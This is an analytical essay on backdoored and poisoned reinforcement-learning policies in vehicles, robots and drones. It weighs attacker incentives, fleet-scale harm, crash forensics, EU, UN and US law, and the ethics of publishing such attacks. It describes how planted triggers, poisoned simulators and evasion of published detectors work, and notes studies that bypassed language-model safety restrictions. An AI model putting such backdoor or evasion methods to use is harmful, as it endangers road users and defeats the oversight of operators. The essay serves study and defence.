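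They also examined a commercial phishing website detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team looked at a few of the others and found tricks that were decades old. They attribute this to cost: "A real attacker will opt for the cheaper strategy to reach their objective." Researchers rarely estimate that cost. Of 88 papers at four leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, only three gave any cost in dollars.

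Other sceptics ask who would want to carry out such attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would have a motive. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the sceptical argument about systems that detect intruders on computer networks.

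Attackers also have many cheaper ways to target vehicles than planting a backdoor. UC Irvine's *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* identifies physical attacks on a car's sensors, which need no access to its internal systems, as the most critical and practical threats. Even some of these may cost too much. One attack the paper describes needs about $10,000 of equipment, and anyone in the street could see the attacker setting it up. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), a European body that assessed the risks of connected vehicles, lists communication links and cloud systems as typical routes of attack and notes that hackers have been able to take full control of vehicles remotely.

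The same reasoning suggests that attackers are less likely to use backdoors. Someone who can tamper with a carmaker's training could often steal a colleague's credentials or alter the ordinary code that runs beside the policy. Altered code can do exactly what the attacker wants, while a backdoor has to survive training, work through a real camera and get past any independent safety layer. A dishonest simulator supplier has no credentials for the car, but its program runs on the client's computers, so the supplier could use it to hide ordinary spyware there, much as an attacker once did through a component of PyTorch.

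The evidence from phishing is less decisive than the economic argument. Phishers make many attempts and get quick feedback, so they soon learn which simple tricks work, whereas a person planning a single crash has different concerns. The phishing study also examined altered inputs, not tampering with training. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can yet prove it.

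### What a backdoor offers for the extra cost

An attacker who compares methods will consider the risk of being caught as well as the price. A simple way to write the expected gain from a method is

$$U = pB - c - qL,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $B$ the benefit, $c$ the cost, $q$ the chance of being caught and $L$ the loss if that happens. Suppose the benefit is 100. Altering ordinary code succeeds 90 per cent of the time, costs 5 and leads to discovery 30 per cent of the time. A backdoor succeeds only half the time and costs 20, but leads to discovery just 5 per cent of the time. Then

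$$U_{\text{code}} = 85 - 0.3L, \qquad U_{\text{backdoor}} = 30 - 0.05L .$$

Altering the code is better when $L$ is below 220, the backdoor is better between 220 and 600, and neither is worth doing above 600. These figures are made up, but they show that an attacker with a lot to lose may pay more for concealment, so it is incomplete to say that attackers use the cheapest method.

Whether a backdoor offers better concealment, or any other benefit worth the money, depends on the attacker. The attacker could be an engineer who trains policies at a warehouse-robot company and expects to lose their job, a gang that wants money from a robotaxi operator, or an intelligence service that wants to be able to disable another country's drones in a war.

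A backdoor in a policy's weights leaves no suspicious code. This helps a malicious engineer whose colleagues check every code change but keep poor records of training, since good records may show who added the training examples containing the trigger. A ransomware gang gains little, because its malware needs to stay hidden only until the ransom demand. An intelligence service gains the most, because it may have to wait for years while the owner of the targeted drones repeatedly inspects the software. It could instead plant a programming error that looks accidental, but that would be easier for a good inspector to find and fix, because nobody can read a policy's weights the way they read code.

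Backdoors can also survive when someone reuses a model. The engineer's passwords stop working on the day the engineer leaves, but the backdoor may stay in the policy and in later versions trained from it. This gives backdoors an advantage over stolen credentials, although retraining can weaken a backdoor, as it did in *BadNets*, and a policy trained from scratch would not inherit it. The gang might reach many companies at once by tampering with a public model, but it wouldn't know which vehicles contained the backdoor or whether the trigger still worked, so the backdoor would be a poor basis for a threat. An intelligence service could tamper with several models, accept that most of the backdoors would fail, and buy the finished drones to see which ones responded to the trigger.

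A backdoor can be triggered without a network connection to the machine. This matters a great deal to the intelligence service, because an enemy at war may jam radio signals or take its networks offline. A drone flying without a link would still respond to a trigger on the ground, while a remote break-in using a stolen password would fail. Hidden code that checks the date or the drone's location would also work without a link, so the backdoor has no advantage over it here. The engineer would have to bring the trigger into a warehouse full of cameras, which a timer in the code would avoid. An extortion gang wants a connection, because it has to stop many cars at once and release them after payment.

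Backdoors are better suited to insurance fraud of the kind Wang and colleagues simulated than to extortion. But a fraudster can already brake suddenly in front of an ordinary driver without corrupting a system's training, and one claim would hardly pay for the extra work of planting a backdoor.

Finally, the harm can pass for an honest mistake. The engineer could call the weakness a natural Trojan, and the company might be unable to prove otherwise without good records. This is a drawback for extortion, because the victim has to believe that somebody caused the failure and can cause another. It would suit an intelligence service that wanted to sabotage a few drones without starting a wider conflict, but not one that wanted to issue a threat. People can make the same excuse for ordinary software, as the dispute over the remote-access program in Unitree's Go1 robot showed.

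The sceptics' argument is therefore strong for criminals who want money, weaker for an insider whose employer reviews code more carefully than training data, and weakest for a state that doesn't need quick results. The phishing study and the surveys of companies provide little evidence about what a state would choose.

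## Harm at the scale of a fleet, blame and the law

The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run copies of the same policy, so they all share its flaws, unlike human drivers, who learn separately and have their own bad habits. The rare situations that expose an ordinary flaw come up in different places on different days, which limits how many cars fail at once. But an attacker can create the situation that triggers a backdoor for many cars on the same morning.

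Take an invented fleet of 2,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day and have one dangerous failure per 10 million kilometres. The average time between failures is

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000\times200}=25\text{ days}.$$

If failures are independent, the fleet has two or more failures on the same day only about once every three and a half years, so the company and the local ambulance service can deal with them one at a time.

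Now suppose the policy has a backdoor, and 5 per cent of the cars pass the trigger one morning. At an attack success rate of 83.5 per cent, the number of activations is

$$2{,}000\times0.05\times0.835\approx84,$$

as many as the fleet would otherwise have failures in nearly six years. But the 83.5 per cent comes from one small indoor robot, and nobody can assume that it holds for cars. It also counts trials in which the robot merely turned or stopped, so 84 activations would not mean 84 crashes.

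The total also depends on how fast the operator reacts. If the 100 cars pass a single spot evenly over three hours, and the operator halts the fleet 15 minutes after the first failure, about eight more cars reach the trigger and about seven of them respond. A crashed car may also block the lane and keep others away. To make close to 84 cars respond, the attacker would probably need triggers in several places at once.

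Regulators have started to discuss such failures. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that makers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules. A British paper for the same meeting discusses remote termination, which disables automated driving until someone withdraws the order.

Two common precautions work less well against backdoors than against ordinary faults. Makers can send new software to a few cars first, but this catches faults that appear in ordinary driving, not a dormant backdoor. They can also restore the previous version across the fleet, but that version may contain the same backdoor. Training two policies separately and running each in half the fleet would halve the number of affected cars if the attacker had backdoored only one, but the maker would have to test and maintain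 both.

### Kinds of harm

Experiments support some of the possible harms much better than others.

| Harm | Experimental evidence | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Simulated crashes, and films of slow research robots colliding | That a trigger would work on a full-size vehicle at speed |
| Blocked roads and delayed emergency services | One simulated car brought back stop-and-go traffic | The effect on a real city and its ambulances |
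| Attack on one person | None on a chosen victim | The whole scenario |
| Staged crash for insurance money | Crashes in all 20 simulated runs | That it would work with real sensors and pay enough |
| Extortion of an operator | None | The whole scenario |
| Military misuse | None in public | The whole scenario |
| Loss of public trust | None involving a backdoor | The comparison with ordinary crashes |

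A policy can block a road without causing a crash by stopping the vehicle in a junction, and an operator who halts the whole fleet for safety may add to the obstruction. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stood at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, and the company suspended its service. Nobody had attacked the cars, but the episode shows that one shared problem can stop many of them at once. An attacker could try to cause a similar stoppage on a route to a hospital.

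A roadside trigger is a poor way to attack one person, because it affects every passing car that runs the backdoored policy unless the attacker shows it only to the victim's car. Using another car's movements as the trigger would work better, but that car's driver has to follow the victim closely and will probably appear in the recordings from the victim's car.

Each time an extortionist demonstrated the backdoor, the operator would get a recording of the trigger. The operator might still be tempted to pay, because if each car in the invented fleet earns $200 a day, a month off the road while engineers retrain the policy would cost $12 million. However, paying doesn't remove the backdoor, and the operator cannot check that the attacker has given up the means to use it again.

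In a war, the backdoor most useful to an enemy might be one that prevents an action. If a drone had learned to ignore vehicles with a certain mark, its owners might blame poor recognition and keep flying it. A drone that attacked its owners' troops would do more damage at first, but the owners would probably ground the fleet the same day.

Loss of trust can outlast the physical damage. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. That crash involved no attacker, and a planted backdoor would give passengers a further reason for doubt, because no available test could show that the replacement policy was clean. A false rumour of a backdoor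 would be hard to disprove for the same reason.

### What an investigator would find

A crash recorder typically stores a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data. It can show that a car accelerated when it should have braked, but not what the policy received from its cameras. New UN rules also require a data storage system for automated driving. This system records operational data around safety-related events, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

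To replay a crash with the suspected trigger removed, an investigator needs the camera images, the exact version of the policy, and the policy's commands from before any safety layer changed them. The video takes little storage, since eight cameras that each record compressed video at 5 megabits a second produce 150 megabytes in 30 seconds. Compression is a bigger problem because it discards detail, so the saved video might not activate the backdoor when an engineer replays it.

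Suppose the recording shows a car swerving beside a piece of foam on a fence. The obvious explanation is that the camera network misclassified the foam as a hazard, and replaying the scene without the foam cannot rule that out.

In a car with separate perception and planning systems, the engineer can also rule out misperception if the perception system correctly detected an open road and the planner still swerved. That check is much harder when one network does everything from sensing to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised this problem at the October meeting, citing the difficulty of reproducing such a network's behaviour and finding the root cause of a crash.

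A fleet attack would be easier to recognise than an attack that causes a single crash, since an ordinary fault is unlikely to hit seven cars at the same spot within 15 minutes. But the crash recorders alone might not show this pattern. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment to the UN rules on crash recorders that puts the location, date and time of an event outside the rules' scope. The investigator would have to get these from the operator, which may have reasons to fear the result.

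Safety monitors can also look for warning signs before a crash, such as frequent near misses. The European Commission tested some of these signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a ROC-AUC of 0.883. Tracking such signs might reveal a policy that is getting worse, but a dormant backdoor need not cause any near misses before someone uses it.

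### Who would bear the blame

In the crash that a fraudster stages in Wang and colleagues' simulation, the real victim looks responsible because the driver behind is usually presumed to be at fault. If the automated car has only driver assistance, its owner may also be blamed for failing to step in, even if there was hardly time to react.

An injured person in the EU may not need to find out who planted the backdoor. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker owes the victim no less if a third party helped cause the damage.

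Makers are generally not liable for a defect if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover it, although member states can restrict this defence. Courts have not yet applied it to a backdoor. It looks strong for a backdoor that no efficient test can find, of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, but weak for one that a published detector would have caught. That holds even if the maker never ran the detector, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

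A supplier's liability depends on what it supplied. A pretrained model that ends up inside the car is a component, so its supplier can be liable along with the carmaker. A simulator never goes into the car, so it is hard to call it a component. The carmaker would probably have to sue the simulator's supplier for breach of contract, and would get nothing back if the simulator was free software from an anonymous developer. Anyone who deliberately tampered with the simulator could still be prosecuted if the police could identify them.

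Britain's October paper considers approving a supplier's driving system separately from the vehicle. This could bring independent audits and avoid repeated assessments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also lists drawbacks, including suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility.

An operator that bought the policy in good faith could still be at fault for how it handled the first reports of a problem. In the hypothetical fleet, a prompt halt limits further activations to about seven. If the operator ignored those reports and 84 cars responded to the trigger, a court could reasonably blame it for most of those activations.

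### What the rules require

None of the main rules in force or about to apply in late 2026 requires makers to test a policy for backdoors. Several require companies to consider tampering in general, and a demanding regulator could use that requirement to ask how a policy was trained.

The most developed rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. A maker must manage the risks from its suppliers, test its security measures before approval, and be able to analyse an attack afterwards. It must also report on attacks and defences at least once a year. The approval authority tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle.

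An annex lists threats that every maker must consider. One is that someone manipulates software before an update, while the update process remains intact. Another is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". Both descriptions fit a backdoored policy. But for the first threat the annex prescribes secure update procedures, which would deliver the backdoored policy unchanged to every car. For the second it prescribes best practices in development, but none that concern training. It uses the word "backdoors" only for a way into a company's servers, and it never mentions training data or poisoning.

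The regulation also obliges makers to assess "any other relevant risk". An authority could therefore ask how a maker checked its simulators and pretrained models, and refuse approval if the answer was poor. ISO 21434, a standard for cybersecurity engineering, offers makers more detailed guidance. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes a close match between the standard and the regulation.

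UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that governments approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules include UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel technical regulation that other countries can adopt. A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after adoption, so manufacturers are still preparing for this one in late 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the parallel regulation must go through each country's own rulemaking.

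These rules cover cars that drive themselves at least part of the time without a person watching the road, but not ordinary driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The rules rely more on this argument, company audits and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

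Flexible rules could in principle handle backdoors better than a fixed driving test, which an attacker could prepare for. But a safety case built on millions of kilometres driven without the trigger doesn't show how the vehicle behaves when the trigger is present, and an assessor has to know enough to ask about that. On cybersecurity, AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules as consistent with Regulation 155, whose list of threats leaves out poisoning. The EU's existing approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, also require a safety management system and reports from vehicles in use.

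A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles. Its proposers argued that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. By April 2026, the group's draft list of 23 risks included data poisoning, and Britain had asked the group to add poor management of the AI supply chain, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The list is part of a guidance document, which creates no legal duty. The group has asked for a deadline of June 2027 to deliver the document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

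The June draft of that guidance is based partly on Regulation 155, so it may add little on poisoning where the regulation doesn't cover it. The Netherlands went further in October 2026 and proposed that makers run an AI management system covering data, model development and changes. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this approach is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests. An auditor would check that a company has a process for vetting its training data, but might never examine the policy trained on that data.

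Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (defined as manipulation of pretrained components). It does not mention simulators. A court might count tampering with a simulator as data poisoning because it produces false training data, but a supplier could dispute that. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", the maker also decides whether to run a detector.

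The duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars or civil drones, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

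Factory and warehouse robots come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and excludes road vehicles. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and design controls that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its software. These records would help show that someone replaced a policy after sale, but they would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the policy when the maker installed it.

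The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A policy that stops learning before sale may not meet that description. Even if it does, the requirement applies to parts that perform a safety function, so a robot with a learned walking policy and a conventional emergency stop could avoid the outside assessment.

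The United States addresses the danger by restricting suppliers. Starting with model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule bans the sale of passenger cars with certain software from companies linked to China or Russia. It covers software for automated driving and for the car's outside connections, and a ban on connection hardware follows from model year 2030. The rule could keep out a policy trained by a hostile supplier in those countries. But it concerns software that runs in the vehicle, so it doesn't cover a simulator used only for training, and it generally exempts open-source software. It also doesn't address backdoors planted by insiders in the United States.

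US road safety law sets no specific standard for poisoned training. The road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and in July 2026 it opened a consultation due to run for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters, including data monitoring and safety management, but none has cybersecurity in its title.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before critical use. A legislator who made this compulsory would have to choose a pass mark, which is hard because current detectors make many mistakes. A maker could also retrain a rejected policy until the detector happened to pass it, whether or not this removed a backdoor. It would be easier to enforce a duty on makers to keep the simulator, data, pretrained parts and training settings used for every released policy. After a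 suspicious crash, investigators could then replace whichever of these they suspected, retrain the policy and see whether the behaviour came back.

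## Whether to publish attack research

Nobody has confirmed a backdoor in a deployed control policy, so most public knowledge of the danger comes from researchers who planted backdoors in their own policies and published the results. Attackers can read those papers too, so publication makes machines safer only if defenders can do more with the information than attackers can.

### The case for publishing

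Defenders cannot check for an attack they have never heard of. Before 2026, a robotics company that calculated rewards in its own code could reasonably have believed that a dishonest simulator supplier could not plant a backdoor, because earlier attacks of this kind needed access to the reward. Rathbun and colleagues disproved this with Daze. A company that has read their paper has a reason to ask who wrote its simulator. The list of threats in UN Regulation 155 would not have prompted that question, because it does not mention poisoned training.

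Capable attackers may also find a method without help. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) makes this argument about short phrases that cause one family of language models to lose track of earlier text. It argues that withholding such findings would leave practitioners "unaware of threats determined adversaries could independently discover". An intelligence service with its own machine-learning staff could probably invent an RL backdoor, but a small robot maker would probably not think to look for one, so secrecy would hurt the robot maker more. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that security specialists have largely rejected relying on secrecy, partly because secrets are hard to keep and give a false sense of safety.

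Publication also puts pressure on makers to fix flaws. A company warned privately can put off an expensive repair for years without its customers knowing. Once the flaw is public, customers and regulators can ask when it will be fixed.

In their ethics statement, Rathbun and colleagues justify publishing Daze as a warning. They acknowledge that a capable attacker could use it in a real attack, but hope that practitioners will "take steps to further secure their training pipelines". They released their code and a full list of training settings so that others could repeat the work. DARPA, the US defence research agency, partly funded it. The only defence they offer is to use simulators whose code the user can inspect, and they say that no existing defence directly applies.

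Other RL backdoor papers balance these concerns differently. Kiourti and colleagues released code for *TrojDRL* and reported that one version of the attack could get past defences that look for a single chosen output. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues described detecting backdoors in running systems as important future work outside the paper's scope. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* presented both hard-to-spot triggers and a monitor designed to catch them.

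### The case against

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object that AI researchers have borrowed the argument for openness from software security, where conditions are unusually favourable to it. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and customers' computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would fully prevent the attack, and every building would have had to change its locks by hand.

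A backdoored policy falls somewhere between the two. A carmaker can send a new policy to its whole fleet as easily as any other update, but it first has to produce a clean one. That may mean replacing a simulator or a pretrained model and repeating months of training and testing.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves. An intelligence service is probably too skilled to be in that zone, but an engineer with a grudge or a contractor hired to run the training may well be in it. This group is small, but its members already have the access that most attackers lack.

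Attackers can also share knowledge with one another, which would make secrecy less useful. But there are no confirmed attacks on deployed policies, so attackers may have little to share yet.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers who are deciding whether to publish to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. They reject the excuse that a rival team will publish soon anyway, or that one more paper hardly matters, because everyone in the field could make the same excuse. A researcher might think one more paper hardly matters because Li and colleagues could already draw on more than 500 papers for their 2026 survey.

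Even a reader with the right skills lacks most of what an RL backdoor attack needs. To use Daze, an attacker would have to write a simulator good enough for a robotics company to adopt, and later get the trigger in front of the finished machine. By contrast, ready-made code that exploits a software flaw can let someone with very little skill break into a computer the day the code is released. This difference is a good reason to think RL backdoor papers have so far done little direct harm.

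The benefit to defenders also varies from paper to paper. A first warning is very useful, but *TrojDRL* gave that warning in 2019. Defenders would learn little from a new paper that only raised the success rate on the same video games, while attackers would still gain a better method. Daze is easier to justify because it exposed a route that companies had reason to think was closed. Huang and colleagues' tests are also easier to justify because they measured how older attacks perform on a real robot.

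Somebody then has to turn the warning into a defence. Few of the practitioners surveyed used RL, so few companies are likely to have staff who could do this. The defences so far are also much weaker than a patch. Detectors make mistakes, nobody can guarantee that a repair removes a backdoor completely, and an independent safety layer blocks only some kinds of harm.

Defences are easier to deploy on some machines than others. A robotaxi operator can update every car centrally, while a warehouse robot that never connects to the internet may run the same policy for years. Companies also can't all install the same fix, since each has its own simulators and suppliers to check.

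A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let $A$ be the number of attempted attacks without publication and $A'$ the number with it. Let $e$ be the share of attacks that a new defence stops, and $v$ the share of machines that receive the defence. If every attempt would otherwise succeed equally often, publication reduces the number of successful attacks when

$$A'(1-ve)<A .$$

If publication doubles the number of attempts, $ve$ must be more than 0.5. A perfect patch would have to reach just over half the machines, and a defence that stops 70 per cent of attacks would have to reach about 72 per cent. If publication increases attempts by 10 per cent, the defence that stops 70 per cent would have to reach 13 per cent of machines. These figures are invented, but they show that the required reach depends heavily on the number of extra attempts, which nobody has measured. If there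 are no attacks today, publication can reduce harm only by preventing attacks that would have started later.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. That reason hardly applies to RL backdoors, but these also lack a reliable repair, which is a stronger argument against releasing a working tool than against describing the idea. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the effects on security, so research that reduces security on balance could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

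### No single maker to warn

Security researchers usually handle a flaw through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected maker first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Coordinated disclosure works when one company is responsible for the flaw and can fix it.

No single company is responsible for fixing an attack technique. Daze does not depend on a mistake in any existing simulator that its maker could correct. Rathbun and colleagues could hardly have warned every company that trains robots in simulation without making the warning public, and a 90-day delay before publication would still have left those companies with no patch to install.

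Even when someone owns the flawed part, other companies may have to deal with the consequences. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large public collection of training images in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its makers took it offline, but companies had already trained models on it and had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. A backdoor in a widely used simulator would leave its users with a similar choice, and some might have no record of which policies they trained in it.

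Researchers who find a flaw in a product sometimes have no manufacturer left to warn. Lent and colleagues describe a thought experiment about a medical implant with a security flaw whose maker has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect patients' right to know about a danger in their own bodies, but it would also frighten people who can do nothing about it. The problem would be milder if a robot maker went bankrupt, because a warehouse can switch its robots off. In such cases researchers can go to a computer emergency response team, which passes warnings to the people affected without publishing them. They can also alert the website that hosts an abandoned model.

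Coordinated disclosure would fit much better if someone found a backdoor in a particular model or product. The finder could tell the supplier, which could withdraw the file and contact its customers, much as Unitree cancelled the access key for its Go1 robot. However, the supplier might have planted the backdoor itself, a difficulty that is rare with ordinary software.

### What followed disclosures about cars

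The history of ordinary car security flaws offers some evidence on whether publication leads to repairs. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (Koscher and colleagues, 2010) showed that someone connected to a car's internal network could disable its brakes or stop its engine. Critics replied that a person with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. The same team responded with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway and colleagues, 2011), in which they took control of the car remotely, including through its built-in telephone connection.

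The team warned the carmaker privately and did not name it in the papers. Wired reported in 2015 that the carmaker was General Motors and had taken nearly five years to fully protect the affected cars. The company had been poorly prepared to update software in cars it had already sold. No one is known to have used the flaw against drivers in that time, so the team's restraint may have prevented harm, but it also left owners unaware of the danger for years.

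Fiat Chrysler acted much faster in 2015, after far more publicity. The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had been sharing their work on the Jeep Cherokee with the company for nearly nine months when it released a patch in mid-July, which owners had to install from a USB stick or through a dealer. On 21 July, Wired described how the two men had remotely cut the power to a Jeep's wheels while the magazine's writer was driving it on a motorway. Three days later, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. By then, their mobile carrier had blocked the route the attack used.

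This supports the argument that makers act under public pressure, since private notice led to a patch that few owners would have heard of, while publicity led to a recall. But the pressure worked because a repair already existed. A change to the network could also protect every car at once, which would be impossible with a backdoor triggered by a roadside object. Miller and Valasek withheld the part of their code that rewrote the software on a key chip, so anyone copying the attack would have to redo months of work. They were also criticised for putting other drivers at risk, but that objection was to how they demonstrated the flaw, not to its publication.

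In a third case, a court delayed publication. Verdult, Garcia and Ege had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system used in car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. They told the chip's maker of the weaknesses about nine months before they planned to present their paper in August 2013. In June 2013, Volkswagen obtained an interim injunction against publication from the English High Court. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* appeared in 2015, with one sentence removed.

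The judge recognised the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the risk of car theft. He also thought the researchers had probably relied on confidential information of doubtful origin, which they had extracted from commercial software for programming car keys. That software was already on sale, so the injunction could not keep the information completely secret. The case resembles RL backdoors more closely than the Jeep case does, because a software update could not fix the weakness in keys and immobilisers already in use. The two-year delay gave makers time to put better chips in new cars but did little for owners of older ones.

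### Repairs and attacks after disclosure

Three famous cases are too few to show how often publicity speeds a repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied a larger sample of software flaws in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* and found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. If a company had a 4 per cent chance of releasing a patch each week, disclosure would raise that to about 10 per cent and cut the average wait from 25 weeks to 10.

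In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full at once with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Attacks began sooner and reached more of the potential targets after full disclosure, but the total number of attacks did not change. Earlier attacks matter most when repairs are slow, because machines stay exposed for longer.

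Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Someone had already learned to exploit each of these flaws, so the increase for an ordinary flaw may be smaller. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure leaves out the many flaws that never became widely exploited, so it too may not hold for an ordinary flaw.

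The benefit in Arora and colleagues' study comes from getting a patch sooner. For most RL backdoors, the maker has no patch to release, so publicity can speed up only slower measures, such as checking suppliers or adding a safety layer. The increase in attacks may not apply well to RL backdoors either. A criminal can use a published software flaw against thousands of computers at once, but must plant an RL backdoor in each target's training before using it.

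### Attacks and defences in reinforcement learning

A count of papers roughly shows how defences have followed attacks on RL policies. The count includes two attacks that Rathbun and colleagues, among others, use for comparison: *BackdooRL* (2021), in which the attacker controls all of training, and Q-Incept (2025), which uses the rewards to identify which actions turned out well or badly.

| Year | Attacks | Defences |
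|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TrojDRL | – |
| 2020 | Stop-and-Go | – |
| 2021 | BackdooRL | – |
| 2022 | Don't Watch Me | Bharti and colleagues; PolicyCleanse |
| 2023 | – | BIRD |
| 2024 | BadRL; SleeperNets; Jiang and colleagues | SHINE; the neural activation monitor |
| 2025 | Q-Incept; PNAct; Chen and colleagues; Beyond Training-time Poisoning | – |
| 2026 | Daze; DGBA | Plan2Cleanse; BehaviorGuard |

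That makes 13 attacks and 7 defences. The list is incomplete. For example, it leaves out the detectors written for the TrojAI programme and an attack that *SleeperNets* cites on teams of cooperating agents. The ratio is also weak evidence of which side is ahead, because one good defence could stop several attacks.

The first defences appeared three years after *TrojDRL*. *PolicyCleanse* came only a year after *BackdooRL* and also deals with contests between two agents. Jiang and colleagues attacked safe RL in 2024, and none of the defences in the table was designed for backdoors that raise cost while leaving reward intact.

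Published attacks did not necessarily prompt the defences that followed them. Researchers were already searching for hidden triggers in image classifiers by 2019, and some would probably have extended their methods to RL anyway. There is better evidence that researchers use published attacks to test their defences. Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard against several of them. Without those attacks, they would have had to invent their own, and might have chosen ones that their defence could easily beat.

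Attack researchers learn from published defences in the same way. Rathbun and colleagues say that recent work broke two defences, BIRD and the filter by Bharti and colleagues, with triggers made to evade them. Makers are better off knowing that a defence fails than relying on it, but for now they have fewer defences.

### What reviews of ethics practice found

Two reviews in neighbouring fields suggest that researchers often publish attacks without explaining how they weighed the risks. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology, including backdoor attacks. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. None of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure, although some included tests on models from companies such as OpenAI. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse more often than papers on altered inputs did.

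The lack of coordinated disclosure is less serious than it seems. Many of the papers attacked old models that anyone can download, or models that the researchers had trained themselves, so a warning might have achieved little. The review also counted only what the papers reported, and some researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it. Warnings might also achieve little in RL backdoor research, where researchers mostly train their own policies.

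Lent and colleagues could find no usable code for 36 per cent of the papers. They criticise this, arguing that attackers will make time to rebuild a published attack while busy defenders often cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports withholding code, because code is most useful to less skilled attackers. Both effects can be real, and which is larger depends on how hard the attack is to rebuild from its description.

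*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers on language-model agents that break into computer systems on their own. Of these papers, 57 per cent acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete measure to prevent or limit misuse. Far more, 91 per cent, described controls on the experiment itself. In nine papers, the researchers had bypassed a language model's safety restrictions, and none of the nine reported telling the model's provider.

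Teams that released their code or prompts acknowledged misuse in 70 per cent of their papers, compared with 44 per cent for other teams. They also more often gave defenders some advice or protection. Withholding code is therefore a poor sign of how carefully a team has thought about harm, especially as most papers that withheld it gave no reason.

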